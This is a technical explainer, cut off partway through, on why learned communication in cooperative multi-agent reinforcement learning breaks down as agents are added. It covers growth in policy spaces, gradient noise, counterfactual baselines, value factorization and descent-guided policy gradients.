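# Why learned communication fails to train as the number of agents grows

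## What grows when agents are added

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a learner that observes part of a situation and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a traffic light or a unit in a computer game. In a cooperative team, all the agents receive the same reward. Because each agent observes only part of the situation, researchers often give them a channel for messages and let training determine what the messages contain, when agents send them and who receives them. This approach, called learned communication, has worked in small teams, but past a few dozen agents the messages often stop helping or never acquire a meaning, and coordination fails.

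Several quantities grow with the number of agents, N, at very different rates, and some do less harm than their size suggests. The one usually blamed for training failures is the combined set of situations and choices, which grows exponentially.

### The team problem

N robots on a 10 by 10 grid have 100^N joint positions, which is 100 for one robot, 10^4 for two and 10^20 for ten. In this example, a parcel also lies in one of the cells, and the team earns a reward when two robots stand on that cell together. The parcel's position multiplies each count by 100, whatever N is. The joint state space is the set of all combinations of robot and parcel positions. If each robot can move in four directions or stay put, it has five actions, and the team has 5^N joint actions, each made up of one action per robot. That is 25 joint actions for two robots and about 9.8 million for ten.

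Each robot observes only its own cell and the cells next to it, so the robot that finds the parcel knows something the others lack. The standard model for this kind of problem is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

- a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent;
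- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action;
- one reward function for the whole team, which also depends on the state and the joint action;
- a set of observations for each agent, and a function that gives the probability of each joint observation;
- a horizon (the number of steps until the task ends) or a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

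A policy is an agent's rule for turning what it has observed into an action. The rule generally needs the whole history of observations, since a robot may need to remember that it passed the parcel three steps ago. Policies that use only the latest observation are easier to search through, but Amato warns that they can be arbitrarily worse. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent, and solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest expected total reward.

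### Learning by trial and error

One family of methods learns a Q-function. Q(h, a) is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a after history h and follows its policy from then on. The simplest version, Q-learning, keeps a table with one number for every pair of history and action, and after each step corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a)]

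Here r is the reward, h′ is the new history, α is the size of the correction and γ is the discount factor. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available next. The agent then prefers the action with the highest value.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is usually a neural network with weights ψ, and it gives each action a probability π(a|h). The agent samples an action, adds up the reward G that follows, and changes the weights (leaving discounting aside) by

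ψ ← ψ + α G ∇ log π(a|h)

The last factor is the direction that moves the weights to make the sampled action more probable. An action therefore gains probability in proportion to G, the reward that came after it, whichever agent earned that reward. Because G varies widely between attempts, most methods also train a critic, a second network that predicts future reward, and use its predictions to judge the action.

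Teams make both kinds of learning harder. If an agent treats its teammates as part of its surroundings, those surroundings change whenever a teammate learns, a problem called non-stationarity. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) illustrate this in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock, but the best reply changes once the opponent learns to play something else, even though the rules stay the same. They also give an example of credit assignment, the problem of working out whose action caused a shared reward. Two agents collect resources on a grid. Agent A observes a resource and walks away from it just as agent B picks up a different one. The team receives +1, so the update makes A more likely to repeat its mistake.

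The most common response is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions, and sometimes the true state. Afterwards, each agent acts on its local information and any messages it receives. A centralized critic fits this scheme because it is used only during training. Many systems add parameter sharing, in which all the agents use one network trained on their combined experience. The agents can still behave differently because they observe different things, and designers often add each agent's index to its input to help the agents specialize.

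### What a message adds

Each robot can now also send one of four symbols at every step, and the designer assigns the symbols no meaning. The robots might come to use each symbol for a quarter of the grid, or a sequence of four symbols for a particular cell (four symbols give 256 sequences, while three give only 64, too few for a hundred cells). Each robot has 5 × 4 = 20 choices per step, so the team has 20^N joint choices, which is 400 for two robots and about 10^13 for ten. For ten robots, the channel multiplies the number of joint choices by about a million.

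The number of symbol combinations a robot can receive grows as well. A robot that hears all nine of its teammates receives one of 4^9 = 262,144 combinations, in addition to its own observations.

As Amato notes, a designer can model communication in an ordinary Dec-POMDP by adding the symbols to the action and observation sets and including any penalty for sending them in the reward. But Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, observe that once messages are regular actions, their semantics become part of the optimization problem. Training has to find both a code and a use for it, and until it does, each symbol is just another arbitrary choice.

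If the robots also choose whom to address, their choices at each step form a communication graph, which records which robot sends to which. Each of N robots can send to each of the N − 1 others, so there are N(N − 1) possible links. Each link is either present or absent, which gives 2^(N(N−1)) possible graphs. Three robots have 6 possible links and 64 graphs, while ten have 90 possible links and about 10^27 graphs. The exponent here grows with the square of N, and with eight or more robots there are more possible graphs than ways to place the robots on the grid. A designer can remove this choice by fixing the graph, for instance by having every robot broadcast to all the others, but each robot must then process N − 1 incoming messages at every step.

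### A small count of policies

The figures so far describe a single step. Policies cover whole histories, and their number grows much faster.

Suppose an agent has two actions, two possible observations and three decisions to make. It makes the first decision before observing anything, the second after one of two observations, and the third after one of four sequences of two observations. Its policy must therefore specify an action at 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 points, which appear as the nodes of a policy tree in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007). With two actions available at each point, the agent has 2^7 = 128 deterministic policies (policies without randomness). Each agent still has 128 policies in a larger team, but three such agents have 128^3 joint policies, about 2.1 million.

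Now suppose each of the three agents also broadcasts one bit per step. An agent then chooses among 2 × 2 = 4 combinations of action and bit at each decision point. Between decisions, it receives one of two observations and a bit from each of its two teammates, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. Over three decisions, this gives 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 decision points and 4^73 = 2^146 policies per agent, or roughly 9 × 10^43. A fourth decision would add 512 decision points, for a total of 585. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) gives the same exponents for a two-action benchmark called Match, which has 2^73 policies per agent at three decisions and 2^585 at four.

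The dependence of 2^146 on N matters more than its size. With N agents broadcasting, 2^N different inputs can reach an agent between decisions, so three decisions give it 1 + 2^N + 4^N decision points. For ten agents that is 1,049,601 points, and the number of possible policies for a single agent has about 632,000 digits. Without the channel, each agent would have 128 possible policies regardless of N. A broadcast channel therefore makes each agent's own problem grow with the team, in addition to enlarging the team's problem.

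These counts are upper bounds, because many of the policies produce the same behaviour. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that two policies are the same in practice if they differ only in what they prescribe for histories that never occur. For example, if a sender never transmits a 1, the receivers' plans for receiving a 1 make no difference. Messages also create their own kind of duplicate. If one agent swaps 0 and 1 in everything it sends, and both receivers swap their reading to match, the team acts exactly as before. This duplication does little to make learning easier, because the sender and receivers still have to settle on the same code.

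Amato counts the joint policies for four agents with four actions, five observations and ten steps. The number has about 23.5 million digits if each agent acts on its own history, and about 2 × 10^28 digits if every agent can act on everyone's history. Messages move a team from the smaller set of policies towards the larger one. The larger set also contains better policies, which is the reason to use messages.

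### What the counts do not show

The size of a space depends partly on how the problem is formulated. In *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, Karabulut and Braun (2026) consider twelve interchangeable agents that each choose one of two actions, a or b. There are 495 ways for eight agents to choose a and four to choose b. If the outcome depends only on how many agents choose each action, one tally replaces all 495, and the 4,096 joint actions reduce to 13 tallies.

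Counting can also increase the number of policies. An earlier formulation counted both actions and observations, and defined policies over those tallies. The description of the problem then grew only polynomially with N, but the number of policies grew much faster, because N now appeared in the base as well as the exponent. Karabulut and Braun instead count how many agents follow each policy. With two decisions and two observations, an agent has 8 policies, so twelve agents have 8^12, or about 69 billion, joint policies but only 50,388 tallies of them. The method requires that the agents fall into a few groups whose members are interchangeable.

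The same trick reduces the 10^20 positions of ten robots on the grid to about 4 × 10^13. In the broadcast example, if each of the ten agents attends only to how many of the others sent a 1, it has 20 possible inputs between decisions instead of 1,024, and 421 decision points instead of more than a million. But the agent no longer knows who sent what, and a robot trying to find the parcel may need that information.

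Enlarging the state space can make learning easier if it reduces the number of actions to choose from. Aso-Mollar and Onaindia (2025), in *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems*, start from six agents with five actions each, which gives 15,625 joint actions. They introduce a supervisor that assigns actions to the agents one at a time, so it never chooses among more than five options. The state must then include the assignments made so far, which turns each original state into 19,531 states. The total count is no smaller, but they argue that deep networks generalize well across huge state spaces and perform poorly with large sets of actions. They report that the supervisor coordinated agents in environments of several sizes. The method requires a central controller that keeps running after training.

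That argument depends on the fact that a neural network does not list states. A table treats two similar situations as unrelated entries, whereas a network can apply what it has learned from one to the other. Its input also does not need a slot for every combination. *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) builds on a well-known method with centralized critics, and its critic takes an input of length N × A + X, where A is the length of one agent's action vector and X is the length of the state vector. In the robot example, leaving the parcel aside, each robot adds 11 numbers: two coordinates, five action indicators and four symbol indicators.

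| Quantity | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions, 100^N | 10^4 | 10^6 | 10^20 | 10^200 |
| Joint actions, 5^N | 25 | 125 | 9.8 × 10^6 | 8 × 10^69 |
| Joint actions with symbols, 20^N | 400 | 8,000 | 10^13 | 10^130 |
| Directed graphs, 2^(N(N−1)) | 4 | 64 | 10^27 | 10^2980 |
| Numbers in the critic's input, 11N | 22 | 33 | 110 | 1,100 |

Papers do not always distinguish the last row from the others. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), which introduced the method, lists as a drawback that the critic's input space grows linearly with N. *Message-Dropout* (2019) describes the same critic's input space as growing exponentially. Both statements are defensible because the number of inputs grows linearly, while the number of joint values they can take grows exponentially. Even the linear growth adds computation.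 The 2017 paper suggested a critic that considers only nearby agents, and in an informal timing test in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (2026), such a critic scaled better than the original with networks of the same architecture.

### Where the exponential growth does its harm

A network with 110 inputs is tiny by current standards. The trouble lies in what it has to learn from.

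Data coverage is the first thing to suffer as agents are added. The training run in *Enhancing the MADDPG Algorithm for Multi-Agent Learning* lasts 30,000 episodes of 25 steps, or 750,000 steps. Two robots on the grid have 250,000 combinations of positions and actions, so a run of that length could visit each combination three times. With three robots it could reach at most 0.6 per cent of the combinations, and with ten, fewer than one in 10^21. The network has to extrapolate to the rest. Its estimates may be good when the robots are far apart and hardly affect each other, but they are less reliable where the reward depends on an exact combination, such as two particular robots reaching the same cell at the same moment.

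Other agents' learning makes the shortage of experience worse. De La Fuente, Noguer i Alonso and Casadellà (2024), in *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that each sample becomes less relevant as the other agents' policies change, so the agents need more and more fresh experience.

Adding agents can also make exploration harder, depending on how many of them have to act correctly at the same time. If a reward requires every robot to pick one particular action out of five at the same step, robots that choose at random will succeed about once in 25 steps when there are two of them, and about once in 9.8 million steps when there are ten. Generalization can't help before the first success because the robots have nothing to generalize from. The parcel, however, needs only two robots, and extra robots may make a lucky find more likely.

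Learning to communicate adds its own exploration problem, even in a team of two. A robot gains nothing by reporting the parcel's position while its teammates ignore the symbols, and they have no reason to heed symbols that carry no information. For learning to start, one robot must send useful symbols by chance while another happens to respond to them.

Finally, adding agents makes credit harder to assign. With two collectors, A's mistake occasionally coincides with B's success. With a hundred, somebody is nearly always succeeding, so the shared reward carries very little information about what A did, and the teammates' random choices add noise to A's learning signal. Credit for a message is even harder to assign, because the message affects the reward only through what a receiver later does, and that receiver has probably heard from many others at the same time. Maisonhaute and colleagues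 make the general point that scale amplifies the other difficulties: with more agents, the environment becomes less stationary, each agent knows a smaller part of the whole, and credit is harder to assign.

Amato doubts that a centralized critic solves this problem, even though it receives every agent's information in an input of modest length. Under mild assumptions, methods with centralized critics are in theory no better than methods that give each agent a local critic, and in practice the results are often similar and sometimes worse. The centralized critic has to average over what all the other agents might observe and do, which makes the policy updates more variable, and it becomes harder to train as agents are added. In one comparison he describes, the best results came from a critic whose designers had picked out the relevant features by hand, which suggests that a critic can receive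 all the information without learning which parts matter.

### Messages as cure and burden

Designers add messages to overcome partial observability, and in principle messages can overcome it completely. If communication is instantaneous, free and noiseless, it is optimal for every agent to share its observations at every step, a result Amato credits to Pynadath and Tambe (2002). The team can then act as a single agent, and its planning problem falls into an easier worst-case complexity class. But the channel also increases the number of choices from five to twenty, and the number of policies per agent from 128 to 2^146.

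Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* that partial observability also makes messages harder to design. An agent with an incomplete view has to infer what the others already know before it can tell what is worth sending. Agents that observe less need messages more, but they also have more trouble choosing good ones.

The optimality result is compatible with the counts because it describes the best policy that exists and assumes that receivers understand the messages, while the counts describe the set of policies that training has to search with no code agreed beforehand. A free channel cannot lower the best reward a team could reach, since the team could always ignore it. So when a team trained with free messages does worse than the same team trained in silence, a policy at least as good as the silent one existed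 and training failed to find it.

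## A game where all must choose alike: how the learning signal weakens

Training can miss a good policy even in a one-step game with no hidden state. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, which introduced the MADDPG method, analyses such a game in an appendix. Each of N agents picks 0 or 1, and the team earns a reward of 1 if every agent picks 1 and 0 otherwise. The best policy is simple, but the agents must learn it from rewards alone, and they start by picking each number with probability one half.

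### One play in 2^N

Let θ be the probability that an agent picks 1. A policy gradient update multiplies the reward by the slope of the log-probability of the chosen action. At θ = 1/2, that slope is 2 for an agent that picked 1 and −2 for an agent that picked 0. Since the reward arrives only when everyone picks 1, each agent's gradient estimate from a single play is 2 with probability 2^−N and 0 otherwise. With two agents, one play in four gives a non-zero estimate. With ten, it is one in 1,024, and with twenty, about one in a million.

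The mean of this estimate is 2 × 2^−N, which is the true gradient. Its standard deviation is about 2 × 2^(−N/2), which is far larger, so the ratio of signal to noise is about 2^(−N/2). Averaging over M plays divides the standard deviation by √M, and it therefore takes 2^N − 1 plays to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. (The appendix omits the factor of 2 and gives 2^−N and roughly 2^(−N/2). The ratio is the same.)

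The paper correctly describes this as an exponentially falling probability of a step in the right direction. The other plays produce no step, rather than a step in the wrong direction, because their reward is 0 and so their gradient estimate is 0. The paper's own experiments used 1,024 episodes for each update. A batch of that size in this game would contain at least one success 63 per cent of the time with ten agents, and 0.1 per cent of the time with twenty.

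Nearly all the difficulty is in reaching the first success, because learning speeds up after that. With a learning rate of 0.05, one success raises every agent's θ from 0.5 to 0.6. For twenty agents, that cuts the expected wait for the next success from about a million plays to about 27,000.

A common way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from the reward before computing the update. This barely helps here because the average reward is only 2^−N. With twenty agents, subtracting it lowers the variance by about one part in a million.

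### The printed proposition describes another game

The paper's formal proposition instead gives the team a reward of 1 whenever all the agents pick the same number, whether 0 or 1. The proof starts with this reward but switches to the all-ones reward partway through. The stated result holds only for the all-ones game.

Under plain agreement, the probability of a reward is the product of all the θs plus the product of all the (1 − θ)s. Its slope with respect to one agent's θ is

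(product of the other agents' θs) − (product of the other agents' (1 − θ)s)

At one half, the two products are equal, so the true gradient is exactly zero for any team of two or more. The proposition concerns the probability that a sampled gradient points the same way as the true one. That probability is 0, not 2^−N, because a zero vector has no direction to match.

Agents can still learn the agreement game. If they all happen to lean slightly towards the same number, the gradient is no longer zero and pushes them further that way. An accidental agreement produces such a lean, and it happens on average once in 2^(N−1) plays. The wait therefore still grows exponentially with the number of agents after the correction, although the published argument does not prove this for the agreement game.

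Suppose one agent in the agreement game announces its number before the others choose. If every listener copies the announcement, the team succeeds every time, and the true gradient now favours copying from the start. But all N − 1 listeners have to match the announcement in the same play, so they are in effect playing the all-ones game among themselves, with "copy" in place of 1. For twenty agents, the expected wait for the first reward is about 524,000 plays with or without the announcement. Even this version is easier than one in which the agents must first learn a code.

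### Noise from teammates

A different problem arises if we change the reward slightly, so that the team earns one point for every agent that picks 1. An agent that switches from 0 to 1 now adds one point whatever the others do, so its true gradient is 1 for any N. But the agent sees only the total. When it subtracts the average total, N/2, its gradient estimate from one play is 1 plus N − 1 random terms, one per teammate, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The estimate has mean 1 and variance N − 1.

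These random terms are cross-agent noise. The figures below compare the counting game with the all-ones game. "Plays needed" means the number of plays that must be averaged to make the noise as small as the signal.

| | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-ones: true gradient | 0.5 | 0.002 | 1.9 × 10^−6 | 1.6 × 10^−30 |
| All-ones: variance | 0.75 | 0.004 | 3.8 × 10^−6 | 3.2 × 10^−30 |
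| All-ones: plays needed | 3 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Counting: true gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counting: variance | 1 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| Counting: plays needed | 1 | 9 | 19 | 99 |

The variance in the all-ones game falls as agents are added, as the 2017 appendix notes, so variance alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The counting game can be solved with a batch that grows only in proportion to the team, but beyond a few dozen agents no practical batch is large enough for the all-ones game.

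Real tasks mix the two. A parcel needs only two robots however large the team is, but in a warehouse with many parcels, every extra pair of robots adds rewards that do not depend on a given robot's behaviour.

### How fast the noise can grow

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a general bound on this noise. They compare two gradient estimates for the same agent. The centralized estimate scores a sampled action with the value of the whole joint action. The decentralized estimate scores it with the average of that value over everything the teammates might do. The two have the same mean, and the variance of the centralized estimate exceeds that of the decentralized one by at most

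(N − 1) (εB)² / (1 − γ²)

B is the largest possible length of the agent's ∇ log π, the factor that turns a reward into a change of weights. ε is the most that any single agent's action can raise or lower the expected return relative to that agent's average action, with the teammates' actions held fixed. γ is the discount factor. In the counting game, B is 2, ε is 1/2 and there is only one step, so γ can be set to 0. The bound is then N − 1, which exactly equals the excess, so it cannot be improved in general.

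The real excess can be lower than this ceiling. In the all-ones game, which has the same B and ε, it shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes bounded rewards, policies that vary smoothly with their weights, and state and action sets that are either finite or continuous and compact (closed and bounded). Its most demanding assumption is that the critics return exact values. A real decentralized critic has to learn its averages from noisy returns, so some of the noise removed from the policy update comes back in the critic's training.

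The bound also qualifies the 2017 paper's argument that a centralized critic helps because it takes the teammates' actions as input and so need not treat them as randomness. This input makes the critic's predictions more precise, but an agent that multiplies those predictions by ∇ log π still gets a different result whenever its teammates act differently. MADDPG avoids this estimate by following the slope of the critic with respect to the agent's own action. Its advantage was still small in a navigation task where agents had to spread out over landmarks. With three agents, the average distance from a landmark was 1.767, against 1.858 for the same algorithm with local critics. With six agents, the distances were 3.345 and 3.350.

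Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured how gradient variance grows with the number of agents. In their one-step congestion game, N agents each place one unit of demand on one of N resources. Resource n has a capacity c_n between 0.5 and 1.5, and if x_n units land on it, the team receives a penalty of x_n²/c_n. The game's true gradient has a closed formula, so they could measure how far sampled gradients stray from it. They fixed the agents' policies at random, drew 4,000 joint actions at each team size, and repeated this for five sets of capacities and policies. Even with the exact average reward as a baseline, the variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

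They call this almost linear, although the variance grew somewhat faster than the team, about 640-fold compared with 300-fold. This may be partly because the number of resources also grows with N, which gives each agent more actions in larger games. The growth is still far from exponential. Compensating for a 640-fold increase in variance takes a lot of computation, but it is feasible with large-scale computing.

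### Comparing an action with its alternatives

If the noise comes from the teammates' contributions to the reward, an obvious remedy is to subtract them. Difference rewards, an idea Amato traces to Wolpert and Tumer (2001), do this. The designer chooses a default action for each agent. After each joint action, a simulator computes the reward the team would have received if agent i had taken its default action and the other agents had acted as they did. Agent i then learns from the difference between the real reward and the simulated one.

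In the counting game with 0 as the default, the difference is just the agent's own point, so it contains no noise from other agents at any N. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes an early version of this subtraction in a game where each agent picks a night to visit a bar. There too, it removes noise from other agents' activity and leaves the agent's own effect on the team. The subtraction also keeps the agent's interests aligned with the team's. The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action, so any action that raises the difference raises the team reward by the same amount. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes the benefit as "learnability", a signal-to-noise ratio that is high when an agent's private reward depends mainly on its own move.

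The method requires a separate simulated alternative for every agent at every step, and someone has to choose sensible defaults. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that in the computer game StarCraft, as in the real world, nobody can return to an exact situation and replay it with one action changed.

Their own method, COMA, replaces the simulator with a centralized critic and the default action with an average. After a joint action, the critic estimates its value Q(s, a). It then estimates the value of every alternative action for agent i, with the teammates' actions held fixed, and averages these values using the probabilities in agent i's current policy. The agent learns from

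A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a′) Q(s, (a′, others' actions))

The sum is a counterfactual baseline. It does not depend on the action agent i took, so it leaves the mean gradient unchanged. An ordinary network for Q would need one output per joint action, or 9.8 million for the ten robots with five moves each. COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and has one output for each of agent i's own actions, so it needs only 5.

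Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles where each unit sees only as far as it can shoot. They compared it with a version that had the same kind of centralized critic but subtracted an ordinary baseline, and with a hand-written rule that makes units run forward and attack one enemy at a time. The figures are percentages of battles won, averaged over 35 training runs for the learned methods.

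| Team | Hand-written rule | Ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 63 | 39 | 47 |

The counterfactual baseline helped on every map, though on the smallest the difference is within the margin of error. On the mixed team, COMA did worse on average than the hand-written rule. None of these teams has more than five agents.

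COMA helps much more in the counting game than in the all-ones game. In the counting game with an exact critic, A_i removes all the variance, so any single play gives the correct gradient. In the all-ones game, A_i is zero unless all the teammates picked 1. When they did, the agent learns something whether it picked 1 or 0, so the proportion of useful plays doubles from 2^−N to 2^−(N−1). For twenty agents, one play in 524,288 is useful, provided that the critic already predicts the reward for all ones, which it can learn only from plays in which every agent picked 1.

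Kuba and colleagues explain the general reason by splitting the variance of the gradient into parts due to the state, the teammates' actions and the agent's own action. They show that a baseline can change only the last part. In the all-ones game, any variance COMA leaves comes from the teammates, because the best direction for one agent depends on whether the others have all picked 1.

For COMA with exact critics, they prove a bound on the excess variance that does not depend on N. Yang and Liu, who cite the same paper, list COMA's variance as growing with N and state that COMA does not suppress cross-agent noise. That is wrong when the critic is exact, as the counting game confirms. It may still be true in practice, since a learned critic's errors could well grow with the number of agents, but that would need separate evidence.

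The remaining noise in COMA comes from the agent's own exploration. Kuba and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses among three actions, worth 2, 1 and 100, with probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 per cent. COMA's baseline is the probability-weighted average, 11.7. They derive an optimal baseline that gives more weight to rarely chosen actions. In this example it is about 43.7 and reduces the variance from 1,015 to 673. In a StarCraft battle with 27 learning agents, adding the optimal baseline to a policy gradient method reduced the variance of the gradient's length by 40 per cent.

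Foerster and colleagues also tried splitting up COMA's centralized critic to make the method scale better, but found that the bottleneck was exploration, as in the all-ones game, and not the critic.

### Splitting the team's value into parts

Value factorization approaches credit through Q-learning. A Q-function for the whole team has a separate value for each joint action, and finding the best one means searching through all of them. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, assume that the team's value is approximately a sum:

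Q(all histories, all actions) ≈ Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_N(h_N, a_N)

During training, each agent's network computes a value for the action the agent took. The algorithm adds these values, compares the total with the team's reward plus the predicted future value, and passes the error back through the sum to all the networks. No agent receives a reward of its own. After training, each agent takes the action to which its own network gives the highest value, and because the total is a sum, these separate choices also maximize the total. Ten robots with five moves each compare 50 values in all, while a full search would compare 9.8 million.

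The method (VDN for short) addresses a failure that Sunehag and colleagues observed when one central learner controlled two agents, in which one agent learned the task and the other became "lazy". They give the example of two footballers rewarded for goals. If one is the better scorer, the other's shots lower the team's results, so the weaker scorer learns to stop shooting. VDN did much better than central or independent learning in their maze tasks, but every task had just two players. Sunehag and colleagues expected the older methods to do worse in larger teams, where most rewards would have little to do with any given agent.

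In the counting game the sum is exact, and N + 1 suitable plays are enough to determine its N + 1 unknowns, one per agent and a constant. In the all-ones game the sum is only an approximation. For two agents choosing at random, the best fit assigns 3/4 to the pair of ones, 1/4 to each mixed pair and −1/4 to the pair of zeros. These values are wrong, but they still lead both agents to prefer 1, which is correct. For twenty agents, the fitted preference for 1 over 0 is about two millionths of a point, which is probably too small for a network to learn.

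QMIX still lets each agent choose separately, but the team's value no longer has to be the sum of the agents' values. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) notes that it is enough for the team's value never to fall when one agent's value rises. QMIX guarantees this by feeding the agents' values into a mixing network with non-negative weights, which another network sets from the true state during training. *QMIX* (2018), which introduced the method, explains that such a mixing network can approximate any function with this monotonic property as closely as desired.

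QMIX has to rank an agent's actions in the same order whatever its teammate does. The all-ones reward fits this restriction, so QMIX can represent it exactly. Plain agreement does not, because an agent should pick 1 if its teammate picks 1 and 0 if its teammate picks 0. QMIX may still choose well by settling on one of the two agreements while misjudging the other. But Rashid and colleagues report later work by Mahajan and others (2019) in which the restriction prevented QMIX from learning the best policy, and more random exploration made this worse. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) describes a general trade-off in which simpler factorizations scale better but can represent fewer value functions.

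In Rashid and colleagues' StarCraft experiments, QMIX outperformed VDN, COMA and independent Q-learning, with the largest gains on harder maps and in teams of mixed units. They also write that a fully centralized critic becomes impractical with "more than a handful of agents", which attributes more of the difficulty to the critic than the COMA paper did. Both explanations can be correct for different tasks. But even a perfect factorization has no reward signal to work with until the team receives its first reward.

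### Guidance from an engineering model

Yang and Liu instead add a second source of information. Engineers often have a formula for how a well-run system should look, even when they cannot say what each component should do. In a data centre, for example, queueing theory suggests spreading the load across servers in proportion to their capacity. Their method, Descent-Guided Policy Gradient (DG-PG), turns such a target into a separate training signal for each agent.

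In their cloud scheduling task, each agent places one incoming job on a server. The calculation runs like this:

1. The system state x lists the load on every server, and the model supplies a reference state x̃ with the recommended load for each.
2. The deviation is half the squared distance between x and x̃.
3. The algorithm works out how agent i's action changes the deviation. Placing a job affects only the chosen server, so the result is the size of the job multiplied by that server's excess over its recommended load.
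4. The update combines this number with the usual estimate from the team reward: (1 − α) times the usual estimate, minus α times the guidance.

Suppose a server should carry 10 units of load, and a job of size 2 brings it to 14. The guidance term is 2 × 4 = 8, and subtracting it makes the placement less likely in future. If the same job had brought the server to 7, the term would be 2 × (−3) = −6, and the placement would become more likely. Jobs on the other 1,499 servers do not affect the term. In the congestion game, the variance of the guidance levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onward.

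The theory makes three main assumptions: each component of the system state changes by a limited amount per step, regardless of N; the reference does not depend on the agents' policies; and moving towards the reference always improves the team's expected return. Yang and Liu prove that if these hold and the policies are sufficiently flexible, the guidance does not change the stationary points of the original problem, which are the policies at which its gradient is zero. For cloud scheduling, they prove that moving towards the reference reduces load imbalance, but they have to assume that this also improves the real objective, which combines queueing and energy costs.

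They also prove that the variance of the combined estimate can stay constant as N grows, if α is chosen optimally. The best α moves towards 1 in large teams, so the team reward counts for less and less. A fixed α of 0.9, which they used for 100 or more agents in cloud scheduling, cuts the variance to a hundredth of its original value. That is a large reduction in practice, but in the congestion game with 1,500 agents the remaining variance is still about 57, and it would continue to grow with more agents. Their result on training time assumes both a fixed α and constant variance, a combination their own formula rules out.

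In a controlled comparison, DG-PG was trained alongside MAPPO and IPPO. The latter two are versions of proximal policy optimization, a policy gradient method that limits how far one update can change a policy. MAPPO uses a centralized critic, while IPPO uses a local one for each agent. The scores are average rewards at each run's best point, and values closer to zero are better.

| Agents | DG-PG | MAPPO | IPPO |
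|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | similar | similar | similar |
| 5 | −10.97 | −21.63 | −23.04 |
| 10 | −9.69 | −29.40 | −28.71 |

MAPPO and IPPO trained for 500 episodes and DG-PG for 200. Cross-agent noise would produce a widening gap like this one, but the evidence is confounded. All three methods used simple linear models here because MAPPO and IPPO had failed with neural networks in about twenty tuning runs, including some with only two agents, which cannot generate much cross-agent noise. Yang and Liu also blame the varied servers, irregular arrivals and mixed workloads. DG-PG also started with information about what a good load looks like, which MAPPO and IPPO had to learn.

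In the larger runs, which used neural networks, DG-PG came within 10 per cent of its final reward in fewer than ten episodes on average at every size from 10 to 1,500 agents. With 1,500 cloud agents, reaching that point took about 35 minutes on a laptop. Neither MAPPO nor IPPO converged at these sizes, so DG-PG is compared instead with Best-Fit, a central rule that puts each job on the fullest server with room for it. Best-Fit was better up to 100 agents, and DG-PG was slightly better from 200. At 1,500 agents, DG-PG scored −10.41, Best-Fit −10.66 and random placement −29.01. In a second task, where power generators adjust their output to meet demand, DG-PG with 1,500 agents scored −13.83, against −18.15 for a central controller that optimizes one step ahead.

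The cloud agents had an easier job than you might expect from their number. With 50 or more agents, each one chose a group of servers, and a fixed rule picked the server within it. With 1,500 agents, each chose among 75 groups of 20 servers. DG-PG uses no learned messages, and the agents had little information to share because each already received the state of the whole system, in summarized form at the larger sizes.

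Adding a message channel would not be straightforward either. The guidance term depends on how an agent's action changes the system at the next step. A message doesn't move a job or change a generator's output until a receiver acts on it, so its guidance term is zero. Unless some other method assigns credit to individual messages, agents would have to learn what to send from the team reward alone, with all the noise that the guidance avoids.

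## The first learned channels, from two agents to twenty-four

Even two agents can fail to learn to communicate from the team reward alone, because sending useful messages raises the reward only if the other agent acts on them, and listening helps only if the messages are already useful. A small signalling game shows this dependence precisely.

### Why two agents struggle to find a code

A sender observes a state, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and transmits a 0 or a 1. A receiver observes only this message and picks 0 or 1. Both earn a reward of 1 if the pick matches the state. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains that the game has two perfect codes. Message 0 can stand for state 0 and message 1 for state 1, or the reverse.

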